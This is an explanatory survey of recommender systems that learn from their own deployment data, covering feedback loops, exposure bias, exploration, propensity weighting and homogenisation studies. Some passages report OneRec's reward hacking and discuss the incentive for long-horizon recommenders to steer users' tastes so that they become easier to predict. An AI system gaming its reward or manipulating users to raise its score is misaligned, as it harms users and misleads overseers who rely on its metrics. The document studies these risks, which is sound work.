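# Recommender systems that learn online: how a model shapes its own training data, and what that means for its objective

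## What it means for a recommender to shape its own data

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large stock, such as social media posts, videos, songs, news articles or products. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. On some services, recommendations account for most of what people use. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) credits Netflix's recommender with about 80% of the 97 billion hours people watched there in the first half of 2026, although the 80% figure comes from a 2015 paper.

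Many recommenders keep learning after release. Some use online learning, which updates the model continually from data that arrives while it is in use. Others are retrained by engineers on data gathered while an earlier version was running. Either way, the new data consist of people's reactions to items the system selected. A recommender's selections therefore help determine its later training data, and they may also affect the people whose behaviour it learns from.

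### Predict, rank, show, record

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022), some of whose co-authors work on such systems, describes the rough design that most commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search then narrows up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, typically by predicting how likely the user is to respond to it in various ways. The system shows the highest-scoring items, often after a further pass that spreads out topics or sources, and records what the user does with them.

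The social network X has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow a real feed through these steps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the main timeline starts from about 1,700 posts and drops any older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a model then estimates 15 probabilities, such as the probability that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The weighted sum of these probabilities is the post's base score, which multipliers then adjust. With the default settings in the code, a reply from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score.

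The ranking depends heavily on the weights in that sum, and the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited does not contain the values X uses. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X kept the weighted sum when it released a new version in January 2026, and that the weights it published that August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A platform can thus change what its feed favours without changing the predictions.

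The responses in the sum are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Stray and colleagues define engagement more carefully, as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is imperfect, since the log records a click even if the reader regrets it.

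### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

The model that predicts clicks is usually trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples with known answers. For a feed, the inputs describe the user, the item and the moment, and the answer is whether the user clicked. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the answers.

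In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the system is in some state (what it has on record about the user, say), takes an action (shows an item) and receives a numerical reward, perhaps 1 for a click and 0 for none. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, and training looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. A recommender built by supervised learning also has a policy, which is simply to show the item with the highest predicted score.

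How much reward a decision gets credit for depends on the episode, the stretch of interaction over which the training method adds up reward or loss for that decision. It could be a single click, an evening's session or a year of use. The horizon is how far ahead the sum reaches. Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the total for a decision is

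G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward that comes straight after the decision, r₂ the next, and so on. With γ = 0 only r₁ counts. For higher values, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb: the sum reaches about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so that γ = 0.99 covers roughly 100 steps. Training that credits a decision only with its immediate result is called myopic. Reinforcement learning with γ = 0 is myopic, and so is ordinary supervised training on single clicks.

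### The assumption that a deployed recommender breaks

The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that training examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the model will be used on data from that same distribution. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that, under this assumption, predicting an outcome must not affect it. Weather forecasting meets this condition because forecasts don't affect the weather.

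A recommender influences the data it learns from. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the theory of predictions that influence their own targets, uses this as a standard case of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The training examples are also not independent, because new examples depend on what earlier versions of the model displayed.

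Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a model's input data caused by the model's own outputs. A crash-prediction system that learned from summer driving will receive different data when snow falls, but this shift is not auto-induced, because the system's outputs did not cause the snow.

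### A feed with two topics

An invented example makes the varieties easier to tell apart. A news feed carries two topics, sport and politics, and shows each of its 1,000 readers one article a day. Half the readers are sports fans, who click on 90% of sport articles and 10% of politics articles. The other half are general readers, who click on 50% of sport articles and 60% of politics articles. The feed currently shows everyone sport and predicts a click every time. These predictions are correct 90% of the time for fans and 50% for general readers, or 70% overall.

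Now suppose that general readers get bored with all the sport, and 375 of them stop opening the app. Fans then make up 80% of the remaining audience, though no reader's tastes have changed. This is covariate shift, in which P(x), the frequency of each kind of input, changes while P(y|x), the probability of a response given the input, stays the same. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and put off moderates.

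Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a loop of this kind with two groups of users, one less interested than the other in the single item on offer. Users left the platform if the system did not recommend the item to them, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. The researchers chose the departure rule, so the simulation is not evidence of how often real users quit, but it shows that starting with about half the users does not protect a group under such a rule.

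Alternatively, nobody leaves, and the general readers come to like sport from seeing so much of it. Their click rate on sport articles rises from 50% to 70%. This is concept shift, because P(y|x) changes while the readers stay the same. Krueger and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a false news story more accurate if they have already seen it once, and presumably take more interest in stories like it. The two shifts can occur together, as they do in the simulated news feed they built for their experiments.

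The feed can also keep showing readers the wrong articles even if nobody changes, because it only collects responses to what it shows. Suppose that in its first days it showed general readers, who prefer politics, ten articles on sport and ten on politics, and got five clicks for sport and four for politics. If their true click rate for politics is 60%, ten articles will draw four clicks or fewer about one time in six. The model estimated click rates of 50% for sport and 40% for politics, so the feed began showing these readers only sport. After a year, the estimate for sport rests on more than 180,000 responses, but the estimate for politics still rests on ten.

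Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, trace the problem to the fact that only recommended items receive feedback. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias and note that a missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or that they never had the chance to click. Pagan and colleagues observe the same problem in lending, where lenders find out about repayment only from the people they lent to.

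Strictly speaking, this is also a change in P(x) if x describes the article as well as the reader, but it deserves separate treatment because the remedy is different. The feed could correct its estimate by occasionally showing general readers some politics, but that would come too late for the 375 who have left.

### When a shift raises the score

Krueger and colleagues begin from an observation about scoring. If designers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes learning and steering. In the invented feed, steering pays better:

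| What happens | Readers | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Sport for everyone, as now | 500 fans, 500 general | 70% |
| The feed learns to show general readers politics | 500 fans, 500 general | 75% |
| 375 general readers leave | 500 fans, 125 general | 82% |
| General readers come to click on 70% of sport articles | 500 fans, 500 general | 80% |

The second row is presumably what the designers had in mind. Nothing in the percentages marks it out from the two below it.

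The ranking depends on whether we measure click rate or total clicks. The last column is also the feed's click rate per article shown, because the feed predicts a click every time. Measured by total clicks, the feed does badly when readers leave, as clicks fall from 700 a day to about 513. It still does well when readers' tastes change, getting 800 clicks a day compared with 750 for the feed that learned its readers' real preferences. A platform that switches from click rate to total clicks therefore stops rewarding the feed for driving readers away but still rewards it for changing their tastes.

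Auto-induced shift is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the collisions do not happen. The system has then altered its own data by making its predictions false, which is what everyone wanted. Krueger and colleagues also do not want to stop every change in what people like. A reader may take up politics after reading a good argument, and it would be odd for a feed to hold that reader's tastes fixed. The worry is that a system will improve its score by causing a shift when its designers meant it to improve by some other means.

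Any feed that loses its general readers gets the 82% in the table, however engineers trained it, but whether training pushes the feed to lose them depends on how much later behaviour the objective counts. Under myopic training, each sport article gets credit only for that day's click, and a subscription cancelled three weeks later doesn't count. The feed in the example drove its general readers off by accident, because of ten unlucky trials. With a discount factor near 1 and an episode that lasts for months, each reader's later behaviour does count, and training can favour articles for how they change that reader's tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that systems with such long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They add that anyone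 who chooses a recommender is also choosing, knowingly or not, how it will influence its users.

A recommender that learns in use can shape its data by accident or because its training rewards it for doing so. The two cases can leave the same patterns in a log but need different fixes, so it helps to ask how the feedback loop changes the data, how it changes the people who produce the data, and whether anything in the training rewards the system for exploiting the loop.

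## How a deployed recommender keeps learning

ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, has published one of the fuller accounts of a recommender that learns while people use it. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a system that sends newly learned parameters to its live service about once a minute. They say that BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses, uses the system, but they do not say that TikTok does.

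### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a user of a shopping app sees an ad for a tent. To rank the ad, the system gave the model features such as the user's ID, the ad's ID and the time of day. Monolith writes these features to one log and, if the user clicks, writes the click to another. A training example needs both, so a program called a joiner matches the two records by a key unique to each request and combines them into an example.

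The features in a training example should be the ones the model had when it made its recommendation. An hour later, the user's history contains the click, and a model trained on that history would learn to predict clicks from a record of those same clicks. Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, guards against such mismatches by storing a cut-off time with every recommendation and rebuilding the history up to that point, as the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) explains.

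Feedback can arrive late, as when the user looks at the tent today and buys it on Saturday. Monolith keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk, where the joiner can still find them when the purchase comes in. A non-click sends no signal, so the system has to wait before it records a "no". *CS3* (2026), which describes another deployed recommender, calls this the label waiting period. Yandex waits at least 15 minutes. If the wait is short, the system labels slow responders as uninterested, but a longer wait delays learning.

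Most ads get no click, so non-clicks would swamp the training data. Monolith therefore discards many of them, which is called negative sampling. Say that 1,000 showings of an ad produce 10 clicks and 990 non-clicks, and the system keeps one non-click in ten. The model now sees 10 clicks and 99 non-clicks, and learns a click rate of about 9% when the true rate is 1%. The odds of a click are exactly ten times too high, so a fixed correction to the log-odds repairs them:

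ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln r

where q is the probability the model learned, r is the share of non-clicks kept (here 0.1) and p is the corrected probability. Monolith applies this when it serves predictions. The correction undoes only the sampling that the engineers did on purpose. The restored click rate is still a rate among the people to whom the system chose to show the ad.

The training step comes next. The model computes a predicted probability p and compares it with the answer y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The usual loss for yes-or-no answers is

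L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and its slope with respect to the log-odds is simply p − y. If the model gave the tent a 10% chance and the user clicked, training pushes the prediction up with a force of 0.9. Had the user ignored the tent, the push would have been 0.1 downwards. The example concerns the response to that one ad and nothing else, so this is myopic training, even when the response is a purchase several days later.

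The push changes the embeddings and the dense weights. Every user and every item has an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents it in the model. The dense weights make up the rest of the network and are used in every prediction. One click can move the embeddings of this user and this tent quite far, but it hardly moves the dense weights, which average over everybody's behaviour.

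All of this happens on training machines, which hold their own copy of the model. The machines that answer users also need the updates, but the model takes up several terabytes and the service can't stop while a fresh copy arrives. Monolith therefore keeps a list of the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer and sends only those, every minute or so. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each take up about 400 megabytes. Monolith sends the dense weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. The live model therefore always combines new embeddings with older dense weights, and ByteDance saw no conspicuous loss of quality from this.

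### What faster updates gain

Fast updates help because users' tastes and the available items change quickly. Liu and colleagues write that a user's interest can shift from one minute to the next. A video uploaded this morning has no useful embedding until people have responded to it. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where posts about a goal are worth more to a fan now than in three hours. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025), which describes Google's system, adds that the available ads change too.

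Liu and colleagues measured the gain in two ways. First, they replayed seven days of recorded ad clicks from a public dataset. They trained a model on the first five days, then went through the last two in slices, testing the model on each slice before training on it. They measured AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect ordering.

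| Time between updates | AUC with online learning | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

So online learning helped a little, and most of the benefit was already there at one hour. The second measurement was a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online learning improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. That effect is far bigger, and it is hard to reconcile with the first because Liu and colleagues don't give the underlying AUCs.

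The two tests also differ in whether the model could influence the data it was scored on. In the replay, the clicks had already happened, so the test measures how well a model keeps up with change that it did not cause. In the live test, each model helped to choose the ads on which it was then scored, so some of the improvement may reflect which ads people saw.

Meta, like ByteDance, has shortened the time it takes for updates to reach its deployed recommendation models. The delay was three to six hours in 2021 and 10 to 30 minutes by 2023, and since 2024 it has been about one minute for the parts that benefit most. Meta reports that fresher models significantly raise engagement but gives no figure. Much like ByteDance, it found that item embeddings benefit from immediate updates, while dense weights can wait tens of minutes.

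Faster updates leave less time for checking. Meta's most careful option tests an update for tens of minutes, then loads it on 10% of machines and monitors it for another 15 minutes. The fastest option releases updates after basic checks and relies on a quick rollback if something breaks. The checks are meant to catch bad predictions. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), about Instagram, describes two measures of model health. Calibration is the predicted click rate divided by the actual one, and should be close to 1. Normalized entropy compares the model's loss with that of a model that always predicts the average click rate, and lower is better. Both measures would detect a broken model, but not one that had made its users more predictable.

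### Which parts of current systems learn continuously

Since Monolith, several companies have moved to generative recommenders, which borrow their design from large language models. Each item gets a short code, usually of three symbols, and similar items share the first symbols. The model takes a user's history and generates the code of the next item, as a language model generates the next word. Meta's GEM is probably the largest of the advertising models. Meta (2025) says it trained GEM on thousands of processors, at the scale of a language model.

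In SONA, the generative recommender that Yandex Music tested in 2026, the whole model that serves listeners keeps training, and new weights reach the service every ten minutes. The median time from a listener's action to a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes, and slow cases take an hour, according to the *Sona Technical Report*. A larger "teacher" model, which scores candidate tracks so that SONA can learn to imitate its scores, gets new data once a day. The codes for the tracks stay fixed.

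SONA can also react to a listener without learning. It represents a person by up to 8,192 past events, and a separate store supplies the most recent ones directly from the live stream. If someone skips three jazz tracks, the next request includes those skips, and the same weights will produce a different recommendation. Learning changes the weights, and therefore how the model responds to skips by any listener. When a feed adapts within a session, the model may only be responding to new events, not learning from them.

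Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a generative recommender called OneRec. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model first trains on logs, then keeps learning from new data as it arrives. It learns to imitate past recommendations, excluding the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play times. At the same time, it is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it proposes 512 videos for each of a sample of users and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The users never see most of these proposals, so this part of the training relies on predicted reactions. In *TAGR* (2026), a related system for Kuaishou's live-stream ads, the reward model keeps learning from the same stream of data as the recommender it scores.

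A learned reward has its own weakness, reward hacking, in which a model raises the reward without delivering what it was meant to measure. When OneRec trained on its own latest proposals instead of those of an earlier, fixed version, the predicted view rate of its videos rose by 5.6%, but the time people spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. Kuaishou's engineers attributed this to slight reward hacking. They also noticed that OneRec, left unfiltered, showed far more videos from content farms, which repackage other people's clips. They lowered the reward for these videos once they passed a set share, and their exposure fell by 9.6%.

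X is less open about its timing. According to the documentation for *Phoenix*, its ranking model, the production version trains continuously on real-time data and predicts 19 kinds of action. In May, X (2026) released a pipeline for running a smaller version, frozen at one point in that training. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised a new release of the code every four weeks. Even on that schedule, an outside auditor would get only about 13 snapshots a year of a model that trains continuously.

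### The slower loops: retraining, tuning and testing

While a recommender learns online, engineers also change or replace its model through several slower processes. These processes differ in the measurements they use and in how long they take.

| Process | What it changes | What it measures | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Weights and embeddings | Loss on single responses | A minute to an hour |
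| Full retraining | The whole model, often with a new design | Loss on logged responses | Every few days or weeks, or when the design changes |
| Tuning | Settings such as the model's size | Accuracy on logs kept aside, or live engagement | One training run or live test per setting |
| A/B test | Which version some users get | Time spent, active users, likes | About a week |
| Launch decision | Which version everyone gets | Gain in engagement against computing cost | Hours to days |

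Full retraining is mostly for changes that online learning can't make. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes small updates minutes apart, a full transfer of weights every hour, and complete retraining days or weeks apart, for example when engineers change the architecture. At Google, a new ads model trains on several years of data in a few days, then keeps training on new data as it arrives. Other systems train on a schedule. *SIDE* (2025) describes an ads-ranking system that was initially trained on 29 billion examples and takes its inputs from models that are trained periodically.

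Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't adjust. Engineers can do much of this using logged data. For example, the SONA team took pairs of tracks that a listener had responded to differently and measured how often the teacher ranked the better-received one higher, giving more weight to larger differences. Giving the teacher 8,000 past events instead of 2,000 raised the score from 0.613 to 0.622.

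Kuaishou tuned parts of OneRec on live users, including how many videos the model proposes per user during reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, OneRec raised time in the app by 1.11% over the older recommender. The gain was 1.49% with 128 proposals, 1.82% with 512, and 1.78% with 2,048. The engineers therefore recommended about four times as many proposals in training as the model generates when serving users, which here meant 512. In these trials, people watched 13% to 15% fewer videos than under the older system. The *OneRec Technical Report* lists the number of videos watched "for reference only", because time was the target.

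An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users who keep the old one. SONA's final test ran for seven days with 15% of users in each group. The number of active users, its main measure, rose by 4.5%, listening time by 6.3% and likes by 11.4%. OneRec's test ran for a week on 5% of traffic. Time spent rose by 0.54% in Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% in its lighter version. Seven-day lifetime, which presumably reflects how often people come back, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. Kuaishou treats gains of 0.1% in time spent and 0.01% in seven-day lifetime as statistically significant. The company then gave OneRec about a quarter of all requests.

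Whether a winning model launches depends partly on its computing cost. Instagram's engineers write that doubling this cost might be worthwhile for 1% more time in the app, but probably not for 0.05%. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models and launches more than ten a week. In advertising, Lees and Martin Montull (2025), who work in engineering at Meta, describe thousands of experiments running at once.

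The pace of these outer loops used to depend on people. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) puts one cycle of ideas, training runs and analysis for an ads model at days to weeks, and introduces an AI agent that runs such cycles itself. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), also from Meta, describes a similar agent that works across a portfolio of production models. The paper argues that the number of cycles senior engineers can complete limits progress in ad ranking more than computing power or model size does. If so, agents will let companies compare many more candidates.

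Each training step in Monolith uses one ad and one response, but an A/B test compares models on a week of behaviour, including whether people returned. Selecting models this way can therefore favour effects on users that no single training example records.

### Whose choices the training data record

A new recommender usually begins with data that another recommender selected. OneRec's first round of training used videos that Kuaishou's older system had shown. Its engineers say they added reinforcement learning for this reason, because a model that only imitates the old system can't do better than it. To make the codes for its tracks, Yandex's SONA team used more than 220 million pairs of tracks that the existing recommender had served together. As a result, tracks that the old system paired were more likely to share symbols in their new codes, whatever listeners thought of the pairing.

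The same problem affects tests. If a new model serves 5% of users and learns from everyone's data, 95% of its examples come from recommendations made by other models. When Kuaishou tested the first version of OneRec, the test group was so small that the training examples came almost entirely from the older system. Experiments can also contaminate the main model, so Yandex drops traffic served by evaluation models from the training stream. Its engineers say that traffic would "close a feedback loop with the training data". The filter doesn't remove the larger loop, in which the main model learns from reactions to its own recommendations.

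Kuaishou later tested the effect of that larger loop. Once OneRec was handling a quarter of requests, it had enough reactions to its own choices to learn from. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions trained by reinforcement learning on about the same number of examples. One learned only from videos the older system had chosen, while the other also learned from videos OneRec had chosen, including choices by the version being tested. This training was also myopic, rewarding each video by how the user responded to it. A video counted as a success if the user watched it for long enough compared with other videos of similar length in their history, and as a failure if they marked it as disliked.

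| Change from the first OneRec, main app | Older system's choices only | With OneRec's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

Nearly every metric improved, but the gain in watch time shrank. Kuaishou calls this "self-iterative optimization" and takes it as a benefit to users. The experiment can't show why it happened. The obvious explanation is that a model learns more from reactions to its own mistakes than from reactions to another model's, but the model may also have made its users easier to please. All five rows measure engagement, which would rise in either case. The experiment does show that the source of the data matters, even when the method and the amount of data are about the same. A small A/B test of a model that learns from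 the shared log is therefore weak evidence of how that model will behave once its own choices fill the log.

Yandex wants to test SONA for several months before giving it all of its traffic. Its engineers noticed that SONA plays a smaller share of the catalogue than the system it would replace. SONA would get few new responses to the tracks it drops, so it could get stuck on a bad estimate of them, as the hypothetical news feed did with politics.

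## How the choice of what to show selects the training data

A recommender can make very bad recommendations even if its users' tastes never change. The invented news feed kept showing sport to readers who preferred politics because it recorded responses only to what it showed. Holding everyone's tastes fixed isolates the effect of this exposure bias, since any distortion must then come from how the system gathers its data.

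### Why a greedy feed keeps its underestimates

A recommender is greedy if it always shows the item with the highest estimated score. After ten trials of each topic, the news feed estimated that general readers click on 50% of sport articles and 40% of politics articles, although the true rate for politics was 60%. A greedy feed would return to politics only if its estimate for sport fell below 40%. Because these readers do click on half the sport articles, that becomes less likely with each day of data.

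An early overestimate does less harm. Suppose sport had instead got eight clicks out of ten by luck, and politics its usual six. The feed would show sport, and the estimate for sport would fall towards 50%. Once it dropped below 60%, the feed would switch to politics. A greedy system corrects its overestimates because it keeps showing the items it wrongly favours, but it gets no such evidence about the items it wrongly rejects.

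Longer trials make the mistake rarer. With ten articles on each topic, politics gets fewer clicks than sport about a quarter of the time, and with 100 on each, about 7% of the time. But a platform with billions of items can't show each of them 100 times to every kind of user. Embeddings help real systems somewhat by letting a model estimate a new video's appeal from reactions to similar ones, though a mistake about one video can then spread to others like it.

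The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The feed correctly predicts that general readers will click on half the sport articles, so it would pass the calibration test that Instagram uses. Comparing models on logged data can make things worse. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that such data favour recommenders similar to the one that collected them. Their example is MovieLens, a film site whose public datasets many researchers use. It recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers a person's tastes from those of people with similar histories, so other collaborative filters will probably do well on its data.

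### Exploration

The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item other than the current favourite to learn about it. In the simplest version, the system picks at random on a small share of visits. Suppose the feed shows politics to 5% of its 500 general readers each day, or 25 readers, of whom about 15 will click. Added to the original four clicks out of ten, this raises the estimate for politics to 54%, so a single day is typically enough for politics to overtake sport. The feed then shows politics to 95% of general readers and sport to the rest, and gets about 298 clicks a day from them, up from 250. It would get 300 if it stopped exploring.

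Exploration did little harm here because there were only two topics and the neglected one was better. In a huge catalogue, random exploration mostly shows users items that suit them poorly. Many systems therefore explore the items whose estimates are most uncertain. The upper confidence bound method, for instance, adds a bonus to each score that shrinks as data accumulate. After ten trials, the estimate for politics has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A bonus of two standard errors raises its score from 40% to 71%, while the score for sport, after 180,000 responses, barely changes. The system therefore shows politics again until it has learned enough about it.

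### Weighting the record

Exploration still leaves much more data on some items than on others, and the readers who saw an item may differ from those who didn't. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this. The propensity is the probability with which the system showed an item on a given visit. If the system records it, each response can count in inverse proportion:

estimated click rate = (1/n) × Σ sᵢcᵢ/pᵢ

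Here n is the number of visits, sᵢ is 1 if the system showed the item on visit i and 0 if it didn't, cᵢ is 1 if the user clicked, and pᵢ is the propensity, the probability that the system shows the item on that visit. The estimate is right on average because an item that appears with probability p counts 1/p times when it appears.

Suppose a system shows an item with probability 0.05 on each of 1,000 visits and gets 6 clicks. The estimated click rate if the item were always shown is 6/(0.05 × 1,000) = 12%. Each click counts as 20 because the item is shown in only one visit in 20 on average. If the system had treated every visit without a click as a lack of interest, it would have estimated 6/1,000 = 0.6%.

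If the propensity were the same on every visit, dividing clicks by showings would work about as well as weighting. Weighting is needed when the propensity depends on the user. Suppose the feed shows politics to half of its 500 general readers but to only 4% of its 500 sports fans. It gets 150 clicks from 250 general readers and 2 clicks from 20 fans, a raw rate of 56%. Weighting gives (150/0.5 + 2/0.04)/1,000 = 35%, which is the true average over all 1,000 readers.

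Weighting increases the variance of the estimate, which is (q/p − q²)/n, where q is the true click rate, p the propensity and n the number of visits. For the item with the 12% estimate, this gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the system had shown the item on every visit. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 22%. At a propensity of 0.001, a single click in 1,000 visits would produce an estimate of 100%. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent such jumps, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

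Weighting also can't recover information about an item with a propensity of zero, because the log holds no responses to it. A purely greedy system gives its top-ranked item a propensity of 1 and every other item 0, so weighting only works alongside some exploration. Weighting also can't undo a change in the users. If months of being shown sport have raised general readers' click rate on it from 50% to 70%, the weighted estimate will be 70%. That is accurate for these readers now, but it doesn't measure what they liked before, and readers who left don't appear in the log.

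There is some evidence that weighting helps when a system retrains on its own data. In a preliminary test on simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make recommendations more useful and users' behaviour less uniform at the same time, but they give no figures. They ask platforms to at least log which recommender was running when each response came in.

### Do feedback loops make users more alike?

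The claim that feedback loops homogenise users comes mainly from the same simulations. Chaney and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users a fixed set of tastes. In every round, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item based on its appeal and its position in the list. An item in tenth place had to be more than six times as appealing as the first to be chosen over it. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

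Each recommender ran in two ways. In the first, it trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the second, it trained after 10 rounds and again in each of the remaining 90, so it repeatedly learned from choices it had influenced. Similarity between two users was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If two people have each picked ten items and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

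When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, and then the difference faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted. This effect grew with each cycle, but users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. A recommender that promoted popular items had the strongest effect across the whole population. Users whose behaviour had converged most with that of their nearest neighbour also tended to get less value from their choices.

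Users' tastes were fixed, so the convergence must have come from the recommendations and the data they produced. But these users had to choose an item every round, could never choose the same item twice and couldn't leave. Researchers can vary such assumptions with *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that reproduces both forms of training.

A second early source for this worry is *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues. They call a loop degenerate if a user's interests drift without limit from where they began. Researchers often cite this paper alongside the work of Chaney and colleagues, but in its model each recommendation can change the user's interests, so its results don't cover users whose interests stay fixed.

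In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested the homogenisation claim under more realistic conditions. The paradox is that recommenders seem to broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what people consume as a group. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years of use with monthly retraining. An adoption rate, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), set how often simulated users picked from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing for themselves.

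They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items get equal use and approaches 1 as a few items get nearly all the use.

| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Users and items | 1,021 users, 1,448 items | 366 users, 9,254 artists |
| Each user's own consumption, as adoption rises | Slightly more even for most recommenders | Clearly more even for all |
| Concentration across all users, as adoption rises | Higher for most; from 0.71 to 0.95 for one called SpectralCF | Little change |
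| Similarity between users, from no adoption to full adoption | More than doubles for three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |
| Each user's own consumption over the two years | Less even at every adoption rate | Less even at every adoption rate |

The effect of a feedback loop depends on both the recommender and the type of product. On Amazon, SpectralCF concentrated demand on a few bestsellers. When users followed its recommendations 80% of the time, coffee sold 36% more than when they followed them 20% of the time, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items similar to those a user already likes, made listeners slightly less alike. This result is evidence against a general rule that feedback loops make users more alike.

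Barlacchi and colleagues emphasize the last row of the table and conclude that the feedback loop narrows individual consumption over time, and that the apparent broadening is an illusion created by comparing only end results. But consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender completely, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. The rule for unaided choices may explain much of the narrowing, because 40% of the options it offers are currently popular items and another 40% are items the user has bought before. Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence of the effect of recommendations, which in these simulations mostly left individual users with a more even mix.

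### When a language model writes part of the record

A recommender built on a language model can also add actions to the data that no user took. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studied three such designs, in which a language model invents interactions for items that have no history, writes profiles of users and items, or generates the recommendations itself. The study ran each design through five rounds of recommendation and retraining on data about films, books and local businesses. In the main setting, every recommended item was recorded as if the user had consumed it, which the paper describes as a stress test because no real audience accepts everything.

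Errors appeared before the loop started. On the film data, the profile-writing model got users' occupations wrong 93% of the time, labelling many of them film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. Among the third design's recommendations, 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the businesses did not exist. The first two designs favoured popular items more than users' real choices did, and recommendations generally shifted further towards popular items over the five rounds. The third design started with little or no such bias, though Park and colleagues suspect that its invented items made it look more varied than it was.

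They also report that the third design split its users into two groups that grew further apart. The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation rose from 3.73 to 9.29, although the groups had nearly the same tastes in film. The researchers formed the groups from the final round and traced them backwards, which could account for some of the increase, because groups chosen for being far apart at the end tend to look closer together earlier. A conventional recommender put through the same procedure showed little or no such separation, so the method probably doesn't explain all of it.

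For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that the language model attended to most was one inserted in an earlier round. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reinforces its own output, but a simpler explanation is that it attends to recent items, whoever chose them. When they replaced half of the inserted items with things users had really consumed, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%, which is roughly what we'd expect from attention to recent items alone.

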